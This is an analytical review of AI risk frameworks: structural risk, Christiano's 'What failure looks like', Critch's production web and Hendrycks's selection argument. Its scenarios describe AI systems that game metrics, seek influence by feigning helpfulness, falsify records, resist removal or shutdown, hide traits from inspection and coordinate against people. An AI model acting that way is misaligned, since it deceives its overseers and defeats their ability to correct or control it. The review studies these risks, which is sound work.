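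Krueger replied that even here it would be odd to say the designers intended the outcome. He suggested that intentions are incomplete specifications. An army may get the strikes it ordered without having wanted their combined effect. This matters for the test that assumes every AI system does what its owner wants, because systems can carry out each order as the owner wants and still produce a combined result the owner did not want.

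### Later taxonomies

By 2022 some writers treated accident, misuse and structural risks as a standard set. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the European Union's AI law, cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for structural risks and holds that organizations building or using AI need to manage all three. But if structural risks are those that one agent's behavior barely changes, a single organization would have difficulty managing them.

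In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan, Dafoe and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm. They drop the word "accident" and sort harm from AI into four areas. In misuse, a user directs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know that its actions will cause harm. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and correcting any one person or system would not have prevented the harm.

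Shah and colleagues use a stricter form of the 2019 test, which classifies some disasters involving misaligned AI as structural. For example, if five laboratories are about to launch systems with the same fatal flaw, fixing one system would not prevent the disaster. Shah and colleagues allow for such overlaps and say their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They also say they would class most failures involving many people and many AI systems, the subject of Critch and Krueger's agenda, as structural risks.

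Later in the same paper they describe structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to act. This description fits the nuclear example poorly. Second-strike forces might become vulnerable over years, but a frightened government that attacks first intends to do harm and may have only minutes to decide.

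Shah and colleagues' examples of structural risk include AI companions that displace human relationships, a gradual transfer of economic and political responsibilities to AI, more durable dictatorships, and military balances that shift because AI makes deniable attacks easier. These are nearly all effects of AI on society. The list omits pressure on developers to cut corners, the subject of the Uber case, though Shah and colleagues warn elsewhere of a race to the bottom on safety and note that military competition could lead states to deploy AI despite the danger of mistakes. The list also includes the possibility that AI systems are conscious, which is mainly a question of how people should treat them, so the category has partly become a place for problems that fit nowhere else.

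Shah and colleagues define structural risks but leave them out of their plan. They reason that each risk tends to need its own solution and that many require new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily create. They add that better alignment methods would help indirectly by giving regulators a practical way to require models to follow their rules. A company's technical plan can reasonably concentrate on what the company can do. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the structural perspective to widen the range of solutions under discussion, and a leading laboratory now uses it to set aside problems that others must solve.

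The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition of a review that over 100 experts helped produce after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The systemic category covers effects on the labor market and risks to human autonomy. Dafoe used "systemic" in 2018 for dangers that emerge from competing agents, but here it refers to effects on society at large, and neither topic is rivalry between developers or states. The review covers only emerging risks at the frontier of AI and is intended to complement broader assessments, such as those of a United Nations scientific panel.

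The one-agent test also gives different results for the two topics. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, early evidence shows less demand for easily replaced work such as writing and translation, more demand for skills that complement AI, and no significant effect on overall employment. Where jobs are disappearing, one employer's restraint would do little to protect the occupation, so the risk is structural. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the concern about autonomy is partly that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking. People can protect their own abilities by using the tools less, so this harm could be very widespread without being structural in the 2019 sense. It becomes structural if employers or competitors leave them no real choice about using AI.

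## Christiano's 2019 account of gradual failure

In March 2019, a month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article appeared, Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong. It described two ways for people to lose control to AI permanently. In one, AI systems pursue whatever people can measure, and in the other they act to gain influence. In both, companies, police forces and governments hand work to AI because it is useful, and by the time they regret it they cannot take the work back. Christiano (2019) argued that people who feared AI were mostly picturing the wrong disaster, in which one powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else.

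Both stories begin with a technical failure. Christiano offered them as the most important problems that would follow if nobody solved "intent alignment," the task of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Competition later helps explain why people keep using systems they are losing control of.

### Getting what you measure

Christiano expects machine learning to widen the existing gap between what institutions can measure and what people want from them. His reason is that machine learning is trial and error on a very large scale, and trial and error suits goals with fast, measurable results. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and use more of the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick signal shows whether the help was good. Similarly, AI systems might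 get much better at raising reported life satisfaction without getting much better at helping people live well.

Crime is one of Christiano's cases, and a hypothetical city shows how a useful measure could become harmful. The city has 10,000 crimes a year, and police record half of them. The police department trains an AI system to reduce recorded crime.

1. The system sends patrols to the streets where burglaries cluster. Crimes fall to 8,000, and recorded crimes fall from 5,000 to 4,000.
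2. With the easy gains gone, the system varies how officers take statements and finds that longer forms lower the count. Crimes stay at 8,000, but only 40 percent now enter the records, so recorded crime falls to 3,200.
3. Reporters expose the long forms. The city shortens them, starts asking residents how safe they feel, and trains the system on the answers as well. Messages that reassure residents and discourage complaints now improve both numbers. Crimes rise to 9,000, but only 20 percent enter the records, so recorded crime falls to 1,800.
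4. Officials can no longer follow the system's methods, so they use another AI system to design better measures. They judge that system by whether its measures satisfy them, and it learns to satisfy them.
5. A new mayor proposes to switch everything off. If half of all crimes entered the records again, recorded crime would jump from 1,800 to 4,500, and the mayor would seem to have caused a crime wave. The detectives who could work without the system have retired, and nearby cities that kept theirs go on advertising how safe they are.

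A system clever enough to do all this would surely understand that officials wanted less crime, but it might not act on that understanding, because its training rewarded only the figures. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed to a real system that played a boat-racing game and collected power-ups instead of finishing the race, because power-ups raised its score. Anyone watching the boat could see the mistake, but the tasks in Christiano's story are harder to watch.

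Police departments have manipulated crime figures without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, cites CompStat, a system that American departments use to track crime and that affects officers' pay and promotion. By Clarke's account, New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent one year, but officers said in interviews that it was down only about 40 percent. If the officers were right, the share of crimes that were recorded had fallen by two thirds. Outsiders eventually caught the manipulation, but Clarke worries that similar manipulation would be harder to catch in a machine learning system.

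Christiano imagines the same thing happening across society. Companies increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to change the world have advisers who convince them they are succeeding. People do get richer for a while, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, so there may be no moment when everyone recognizes the problem. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Human wishes end up as one of many influences on the future, and a fairly weak one.

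### Systems that seek influence

Training searches through a huge number of possible systems and keeps those that score well. Some possible systems might act mainly to gain influence. Christiano points out that these would score well too, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to get more responsibility. Giving more power to systems that seem helpful would then reward the influence-seeking ones for seeming helpful.

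Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals and the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But engineers modify systems gradually, and might get one that roughly does the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to fake good behavior. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

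At first, such systems would mostly be useful. Now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People would fix these failures, and if they fixed the small ones well, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more. They would also need AI to catch the cleverest of these systems, and training could make that AI influence-seeking too.

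Eventually society would depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large share of them failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a cascade, in which some systems stop cooperating and the disruption pushes others to do the same. Afterward, people would face powerful systems that they could not remove. People could also lose control quietly, and generals might one day give an order and find that the machines ignored it.

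One commenter doubted that the systems would fail together, because those with the most influence would also have the most to lose. The commenter said that world leaders could all launch coups on the same day but don't, because they have no way to coordinate. Another commenter answered that during China's warlord era many military commanders seized power at around the same time without much coordination. The first commenter still thought that systems each as powerful as a country could easily cause such a catastrophe, but that it would be difficult for systems each as powerful as a company.

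### The technical and competitive ingredients

In the measurement story, the technical problem is that nobody knows how to train a system toward a goal that people cannot easily check. If people knew how, the police system would reduce crime itself, not just the crime figures. Competition makes the mistake hard to undo, because those who hold back lose money, votes or military strength to those who don't. A city without rivals could still be misled by falling crime figures, but it would lose less by switching the system off.

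The influence-seeking story depends less on rivalry between people. Training can produce influence-seeking systems that pass every test, and a single world government could make that mistake as easily as competing companies could. Christiano emphasizes competition mainly among the systems themselves, since those that try to expand their influence tend to end up with more of it. Rivalry between companies or states would add to the danger by discouraging them from paying for safeguards.

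The test set out earlier assumes that every AI system does what its owner wants. By that test, competition therefore mostly amplifies the failures in Christiano's account. The influence-seeking story could not happen under that assumption. The measurement story might still happen in part, because a police chief whose promotion depends on recorded crime may want the records to look good, and a perfectly aligned system would help the chief do that. Clarke worried in a footnote that the story could happen even with intent alignment solved, but did not pursue the idea.

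Christiano wrote that none of his concerns were novel. He called the end of the measurement story "going out with a whimper," a word Bostrom had used similarly in 2002. Unlike the main argument of *Superintelligence*, Christiano's stories need no single superintelligent agent and no sudden jump in ability. He wrote in a comment that he wanted to show failure under something like "business as usual," so that people who doubted a fast takeoff would not think they had refuted the whole risk. He expected a fast takeoff to produce the same basic problems inside one laboratory. In a recorded talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes the most likely danger as a world in which very few people understand the most important domains.

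The account's quiet tone misled some readers. A Vox article described the measurement story as ending in human irrelevance and treated "influence" as persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant the word to include control of the military. He conceded that the measurement story was "misleading" because it describes the last period in which people could still have prevented disaster. He thought machines might take over by force perhaps a year later.

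### Why nobody reverses it

Christiano's post did not fully explain why people could not fix the problem after noticing it. Clarke gave five reasons. Companies and governments that stop using the systems lose out to those that continue. People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation. The figures look good, so the harm is open to dispute. Society forgets how to manage without AI. The systems resist changes that would lower their scores.

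The first reason is a collective action problem, which Clarke best illustrates with the colonization of New Zealand. Māori tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had good reason to sell land to the British for weapons, but together the tribes lost control of the country. By Clarke's figures, the British bought over 30 percent of New Zealand in 1848 for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. An enforceable pact among the tribes might have stopped the sales. But the British had their own aims and turned to confiscation and war once trade no longer served them, so the case also involves something like misalignment.

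Rohin Shah liked the comparison but expected dependence on AI and resistance from it to matter more than the other three reasons. Christiano gave a similar explanation in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He expected that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world and would not want people to do so. If that is right, an agreement to stop would have to come before that point.

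The two stories may not end equally badly. Clarke, in *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, suggests that systems pursuing crude versions of human wishes might leave people alone, while systems with unrelated goals would have no reason to. Respondents to the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* considered the two stories about equally likely.

### The 2021 story

In 2021 Christiano published a more detailed version of the measurement story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" means that the fault is in the goal people train the systems toward, which the systems learn faithfully. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected.

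In this scenario, AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons, and eventually people can judge them only by results. Early failures are easy to fix. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. People respond by penalizing any result that later turns out to be fraudulent, auditing the auditors and adding hundreds of cameras. When criminals start using drones to kidnap and extort, new rules make attacks traceable and the attacks stop.

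Each repair works but makes the world harder to understand. The systems learn to avoid anything that would ever show up as trouble. People train some AI watchdogs to be skeptical, but these always report a problem they can't explain, while the others always report that all is well. In the end, machines take over the sensors and data centers, falsify the records so that they permanently show perfect results, and kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene.

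For a time, people understand enough to shut the factories down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can show it forecasts of this. The United States and China could have prevented the disaster at this stage by stopping together, so the disaster would be a coordination failure under Bostrom's test if both would have agreed to stop.

But countries in the story do cooperate, signing treaties against some of the worst abuses. The treaties seem to work because nobody is dying, but nobody can tell what they do, because the evidence comes from the same machines. Coordination would save these people only if they used it to stop, or to wait until someone knew how to build systems that would report problems honestly. Christiano wrote that the story was similar in many ways to one Critch had just published, though they disagreed about whether better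 alignment would be enough to prevent such outcomes.

Later that year, Clarke and a co-author compared seven stories of AI takeover, including both of Christiano's from 2019 and the one from 2021. They sorted the stories by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems pursue. When the takeover is sudden, nobody has time to respond, but a story about a slow takeover has to explain why companies and governments keep deploying dangerous systems for years. They explained this by competitive pressure, which has to be stronger when the accidents along the way are more alarming.

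This reading gives coordination more weight than Christiano did in 2019. It also makes the slow stories depend on pressure that may not exist. Large technology companies have plenty of cash, and governments already regulate banks and hospitals to prevent much smaller harms. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even when doing so might have brought a temporary advantage. But countries kept burning fossil fuels long after scientists warned about the climate. People are more likely to stop when the damage is quick and obvious and falls on whoever causes it. In Christiano's measurement story, the damage is slow and doesn't show up in the figures, so fossil fuels are the closer comparison.

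## Robust agent-agnostic processes and the production web

Christiano's stories begin with a failure to align AI systems with the people who use them. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, question whether achieving that alignment would be enough. They list 29 research directions that might help prevent human extinction and sort them by the number of people and AI systems involved.

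### From one user and one system to many

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines. They name the human side first:

- Single/single: one person or well-organized institution delegates to one AI system.
- Single/multi: one person or institution delegates to several systems.
- Multi/single: several people or institutions share one system.
- Multi/multi: several people or institutions delegate to several systems, as rival companies or armies would.

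Most technical safety research at the time concerned the single/single case. Critch and Krueger argue that this case would not last once a system became powerful. Outsiders would want a say over it, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also earn money by selling copies, and competitors would try to build their own. Solving the single/single problem would therefore soon produce a multi/multi world, with problems of its own.

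Critch and Krueger leave open how well people would cope. The Montreal Protocol, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer, gives some reason for optimism. But in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, competing firms' trading programs interacted to cause a sudden plunge in the stock market. Critch and Krueger also ask readers to imagine that half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster, which might speed up science and diplomacy but also pollution and attempts to seize power. They conclude that researchers should prepare for the multi/multi case before it arrives.

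Small risks also add up over many repetitions. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch considers an AI operation repeated a million times. If each repetition is 99.99994 percent safe, the chance that all of them go well is about 55 percent.

One danger *ARCHES* describes is that companies that run without people might learn to mine, manufacture and trade entirely among themselves, leaving people with nothing to offer in exchange for the companies' restraint. Machines can work underwater or in space, but people need particular air, water, food and temperatures. An automated economy that no single developer built could destroy these conditions as a side effect.

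People could lose their economic roles gradually. In one example, a business owner named Alice writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire specialists who know how to rank higher in search results, so she pays a firm to design its layout. When she falls behind again, she lets the firm choose her headlines, and eventually it writes the posts. Each step helps Alice compete, but she ends up with no part in writing the blog.

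### Testing whether the participants matter

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) calls processes like this one robust agent-agnostic processes, meaning that they tend to continue no matter which agents carry out their parts. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the group keeps going and that friend catches up. It is agent-agnostic because any of them can lead. Critch points out that it may be easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to persuade one friend. Similarly, changing the rules for every AI company might be easier than changing one company, and do more good.

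A robust process needs a control loop, meaning feedback that pushes events back on course after a disturbance. This requirement goes beyond the one-agent test for structural risk. One driver who gives up a car barely affects the climate, but that could be because one car's emissions are tiny. There is a control loop only if other people offset the change, for example by buying more fuel because lower demand has made it cheaper.

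Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explains it in terms of roles. He argues that the relationship between producers and consumers in a market explains major decisions better than the identity of particular firms does. He would look at whether the market has monopolies, unions or effective regulators before asking what any one company might do. He thinks the most likely route to disaster is a market failure that calls for new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI firms.

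Replacing one participant and checking whether the outcome changes gives different results for markets, arms races and wars.

Suppose ten firms of equal size compete. Automated firms grow by 20 percent a year, and firms that keep people in charge grow by 5 percent. If one firm refuses to automate, its market share falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent in ten years, whichever firm it is. If five refuse, their combined share falls from 50 percent to 21 percent in ten years and 6 percent in twenty. Human management survives only if nearly all the firms keep it. But a monopolist could keep its human managers without losing customers, so the process is agent-agnostic only where firms compete. Antitrust action that breaks up a monopoly could therefore increase the pressure to automate.

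Critch counts a race to the bottom on safety as a robust agent-agnostic process, though he notes that some industries have raced to the top. In the no-information case of the 2013 race model, with enmity and *µ* both at 1, removing one of five teams cuts the risk of disaster only from 80 to 75 percent, while removing one of two cuts it from 50 percent to zero. The outcome of a two-team race therefore depends heavily on who the teams are.

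Critch imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's arsenals, each threatening to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the machines retaliate automatically. In the other, officials follow public orders to retaliate when the machines report an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, so the process is agnostic about whether officials or machines carry out the threat. The outcome might depend heavily on who governs, because a country whose new government had dropped the threat would not respond to a false alarm with annihilation.

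### The production web, stage by stage

Critch's main example is the production web, a network of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need people. He does not say which agreements could have stopped it, but the incentives at each stage suggest some candidates.

The scenario begins when software companies sell an assistant that studies a firm's cash flow and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their teams almost without them. An agreement to limit the software would be easiest to keep at this stage, before any company depends on it. But nobody has a reason to propose one, because the sellers want customers and the managers want less work.

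The software then spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives. Firms that keep people in charge start to fall behind, so they automate too. Many firms might prefer a rule requiring a person to approve every major decision, as long as it also bound their competitors.

Highly automated firms negotiate faster and more creatively, which gives them a reason to trade with one another. Firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities join with robotic factories that can build almost anything, and together they can supply all their own needs. One firm's software learns to improve the management software, and within a few years most of the firms replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. An agreement to keep some essential input, such as land or electricity, under human control would leave the firms dependent on people.

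Next, the firms stop waiting for slow human banks and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer track their transactions. In another version, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must do the same or lose influence. By this stage, only an international agreement could work.

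In the production web scenario, boards of directors could still question their automated chief executives regularly, but doing so slows a company down. Each board lets its own system act without asking, while wishing that other boards would keep supervising theirs. Directors lose track of whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Lawsuits also fail, because American antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. An agreement among boards to keep supervising their companies may be the last workable one.

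By the time everyone realizes that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them, so even unanimous agreement would come too late. In one version, governments could shut the factories down only by fighting a civil war. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

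Critch varies the details to show that competitive pressure can lead to the same result in different ways. Software can replace engineers before managers, and banks can adapt or lose their customers. In a much faster version, a company releases software that lets anyone set up an automated organization to broker deals in a new digital currency. Within 150 days these organizations have agreements with almost every major company. They build free houses and publish favorable news, and the grateful public sees little reason to object. In the second year, three of the organizations start covering the planet with factories that build more factories.

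One reviewer, who assigns Critch's post to everyone they mentor in alignment, still objects that its stories assume too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist automation. In the ten-firm example, if the automated firms grew by 6 percent a year instead of 20, the one firm that had not automated would have about 9 percent of the market after ten years, and governments would have much longer to act.

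Competition alone also doesn't explain how automated firms end up ruining farmland. Critch describes the firms' real goals as large, opaque sets of numbers that training tuned for productive business, so those goals could differ from what shareholders want. Christiano and others objected that this made it a story about misaligned AI.

### Bargaining, governance and accountable machines

Critch sees two kinds of remedy as complementary. Developers could ensure that every AI system strongly prefers human survival, and societies could reduce competitive pressure and make dealings between companies and countries more cooperative. He thinks researchers neglect the second kind, which he regards as partly a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested parties produce a good result.

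Critch's 2020 post scores existing research areas by how much they help prevent an existential catastrophe, and he calls the scores entirely subjective. Teaching machines people's preferences gets 1 out of 10 because, he argues, companies would do this work anyway to sell products, and better alignment could bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties. Research on systems of many learning agents gets 2, because it could help companies deploy fleets of machines that cooperate with one another and exclude people.

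Critch gives accountability and interpretability 8 each. Interpretability is the effort to make an AI system's reasoning understandable. Institutions that rely on AI could become unable to understand one another, which would make agreements between them harder. He gives 7 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms for combining many people's preferences into a group decision. He expects that automated activity will become too fast for people to supervise, and that other algorithms will therefore have to hold it to rules people have chosen.

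Research can also make regulation easier to pass. If nobody knows how to comply with a proposed rule, a company can dismiss it as technically impossible. A published method makes that excuse harder to defend, so Critch urges researchers to work on ways to comply with rules that the public may want 10 to 30 years later.

*ARCHES* proposes looking for "human-compatible equilibria," economic and social roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace a person with a machine. People may lose such roles because they are slower, make worse decisions or cannot prove that they are trustworthy. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes prove that they are. In 2019 Critch showed that two such programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by proving facts about each other's behavior. He and Krueger suggest using models of human decision-making to extend this kind of trust to people,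 who might otherwise be shut out of deals between machines.

### The 2024 estimate

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimates about a 35 percent chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and goes extinct. He adds a 50 percent chance that people gradually cede control to an automated economy and then die out from pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination of these, for a total of 85 percent. He thinks the gradual process would most likely become irreversible in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

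Critch counts the two outcomes separately, so the 50 percent is the overall chance that humanity avoids the early disaster but dies out later. He puts the chance of avoiding the early disaster at 65 percent, so his figures imply that humanity would still have about a 77 percent chance of dying out after surviving the arrival of AGI. These are personal forecasts that he does not derive from a model.

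The essay also changes Critch's explanation for extinction. Competition still matters, but he now expects extinction because 1 to 10 percent of people will tolerate machines replacing humanity and will gain power as the economy automates. He calls this attitude "successionism" and says he has met it often among AI developers. Perfectly obedient AI would not help if it obeyed successionists. This explanation is less agent-agnostic, since the outcome depends partly on what a particular minority wants. The two explanations are compatible if competition rewards whoever has the fewest scruples about replacing people.

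Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as health care, farming and education. Their owners would have a commercial interest in lobbying to keep people alive. He chose to work in health care himself. One reader of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* asked how people could keep such political influence without economic or military power. Critch agreed that they could not, and said they must keep some power to survive. Another reader pointed out that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, and could probably outvote or outspend the successionists if they recognized the danger in time.

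### What would count as evidence

Critch argues that identifying a control loop lets people predict broad trends without knowing the details. If competition rewards faster production, one can expect machines to replace people without knowing whether managers or engineers will be replaced first. This prediction is hard to falsify, because if firms have not replaced their managers, a defender can say that they will eventually. A fair test would require stating the outcome and the deadline in advance.

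One could measure how agent-agnostic a process is by the share of one participant's withdrawal that the others offset. If a company cancels plans to automate 1,000 jobs and its rivals automate 900 more than they otherwise would have, the offset is 90 percent. An offset near 100 percent would support Critch's description, and one near zero would count against it. If other companies copied the restraint, the offset would be negative, and a single company could start a race to the top.

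Researchers could look for such offsets when a firm goes bankrupt, a founder dies or one country bans a technology. They would need comparable cases to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Simulations make it easier to swap participants, but real firms and governments may not behave like simulated agents. Evidence against the concept would include slow adopters keeping their customers for decades, or similar markets developing very differently depending on who ran the leading firms.

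Researchers would also need to check that changing the rules changes the outcome. Drug regulation, which binds every company, is an encouraging case. If neither new participants nor new rules change the outcome, the cause may be something else, such as a technology so cheap that everyone wants it even without competition. Better bargaining would then do little to prevent the outcome.

Critch's stories are not evidence, because he wrote each version to reach the same ending. Economists could test the early stages by studying firms that are automating now. The final stage, in which companies that no longer need people destroy what people need to live, has no close precedent. Even with strong evidence about the early stages, Critch's 50 percent estimate would still rest mostly on his judgment.

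## Natural selection and the AI race in the risk overviews of 2023

Critch's processes continue because competitors replace anyone who drops out. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes that replacement as evolution. He argues that companies and armies will keep copying the AI systems that help them win, and that the systems best at getting copied will tend to be selfish. If he is right, people could lose control of their future even if some developers build safe AI, because other developers' systems would spread faster.

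### Three conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires DNA or living things, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three.

- *Variation.* Individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AI systems, because companies, armies and private users want different things, and because a varied group of systems usually makes fewer mistakes than a single one.
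- *Retention.* Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing systems, reuse their designs and training data, and imitate what worked.
- *Differential fitness.* Some variants spread more than others. Customers buy more of a cheaper or more accurate system, and rivals copy it.

These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks points out that languages, musical genres and car designs meet them too, but nobody expects those to take over. He thinks AI is different because AI systems can act on their own, could eventually do without people, and compete with people for the same roles.

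Meeting the conditions doesn't determine which traits will spread or how fast, so Hendrycks uses the Price equation to measure both. If copies are exact, the average level of a trait changes each round by Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, where *z* is an individual's level of the trait, *w* is the number of copies that individual leaves and *w̄* is the average of *w*.

In one of Hendrycks's stories, some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, and less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 agents have the looser rule, and that each of these leaves an average of 1.1 copies per round while each strict agent leaves 1. The covariance between having the looser rule and the number of copies is 0.009, and the average number of copies is 1.01, so the share of agents with the looser rule rises from 10 to 10.9 percent in the first round. It reaches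 half after about 23 rounds, which might take an AI population very little time. But if auditors shut down more than 9.1 percent of the agents with the looser rule in every round, that rule dies out. Both cases are natural selection in Lewontin's sense.

### Why selfish systems might spread

Hendrycks calls an AI system's behavior "selfish" if it spreads the system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. The lions do not intend to spread their genes, but genes for killing rivals' cubs spread faster than genes for sparing them.

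A company with two equally capable AI systems is more likely to drop the one it can easily switch off than the one it has built into its daily operations. As a result, systems that are hard to remove accumulate, though nobody wanted that. Systems that only seem useful may spread in the same way, because buyers can only choose systems based on what they notice.

Rivalry also pushes people to give such systems more freedom. Hendrycks imagines a war in which commanders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but are certain to lose if they hold back while the enemy does not. An example with invented values shows how this can leave both sides worse off. Victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and a loss of control −2 to both sides. Each side that hands its weapons over to AI adds its own 10 percent risk, and evenly matched sides each win half the time. One side's expected payoffs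 are then as follows:

| | Enemy holds back | Enemy hands over control |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| **Hand over control** | 0.7 | 0.025 |

Each side does better by handing over control whatever the enemy does, so both do it. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.025, compared with 0.5 if both had held back, and there is a 19 percent chance that at least one loses control. This is a prisoner's dilemma. By the test set out earlier, competition here amplifies a technical danger, since the catastrophe occurs only if weapons stop obeying.

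Evolution produces cooperation as well as conflict. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with group members that have failed to feed. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such behavior would lead AI systems to cooperate with one another rather than with people.

Returning favors is worthwhile only while the other party has something to offer. People seldom trade favors with ravens, for example. Natural selection favors helping relatives when the benefit to them, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds what the helper gives up, but people are more closely related to cows than to AI. Competition between groups would protect people only if groups that include them outperformed groups made up entirely of AI systems. Highly intelligent systems might work out what is morally right, but this would protect people only if moral truths exist and are good for people, and if the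 systems act on them.

These replies are strongest once AI systems no longer need people. Until then, being useful to people is the surest way for a system to get copied, so selection favors cooperating with them. The argument therefore depends on competition making AI systems independent of people before anyone can stop it.

### Hendrycks's countermeasures

Hendrycks proposes several layers of defense and expects each to have flaws. Some concern the goals that developers give a system. In a "moral parliament," for example, the system simulates delegates for different ethical theories, in proportion to how plausible people find each theory, and follows the agreement they reach. Utilitarian delegates might want to replace people with machines that experience pleasure more efficiently, while Kantian delegates would refuse to allow killing people. The two groups might agree to keep people alive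 and make them happy.

Developers could also use defenses that work inside a system, such as an "artificial conscience" that blocks immoral actions or tools that inspect the system's reasoning for hidden plans. Hendrycks warns that even an honest system could mislead its overseers if it believed a flattering account of itself, as people often do.

He also suggests helping AI systems form a "Leviathan," a coalition that would restrain any member trying to dominate the rest. Some anthropologists think human groups learned to control bullies this way. The coalition would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the members united against people.

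Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and to negotiate treaties. He would also withhold rights from AI systems for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems spread.

Most of these measures put whoever adopts them at a disadvantage to less careful rivals. Regulation avoids this problem by binding everyone, at least within a country. So Hendrycks ends by urging companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures."

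### Whether developers are breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Poodles meet the conditions as well as wolves do, but breeders have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so selection has made many breeds meek. AI developers likewise decide which systems to release, change or abandon, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

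They also object that the word "selfish" changes meaning. A cocker spaniel isn't hungry for power, even though one could say that its genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears. The objection is relevant to Hendrycks's list of selfish behaviors, which includes automating a task and leaving people jobless, because a perfectly obedient system can do that.

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that developers will choose whatever keeps them competitive, so market pressure works through their choices. A system could also hide a bad trait until it passes inspection, as Volkswagen's cars did with software that reduced emissions only during tests.

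Boudry and Friederich answer that a system hiding its selfishness must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain where the trait came from. A Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it. This weakens the claim that evolution creates selfish AI. But if training produced an influence-seeking system for some other reason, as Christiano feared, selection could still preserve it.

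Their best evidence about markets comes from aviation and nuclear power, both of which became safer while companies competed. They credit better engineering, regulation and customers who cared about safety. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Hendrycks also admires aviation's safety record and notes that deaths in American commercial flying fell by 95 percent in 20 years. Both sides agree that competing companies can benefit from being safe under the right rules.

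Airlines have a strong reason to be careful, because passengers can choose their airline and may die if it is careless. But an AI agent that deceives a regulator or sabotages a competitor may harm people who were never its customers. In such cases the breeders' own preferences could be the problem. Boudry and Friederich concede that a domesticated system need not be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. They add that AI has so many uses that regulators would struggle to list all the ways it could fail.

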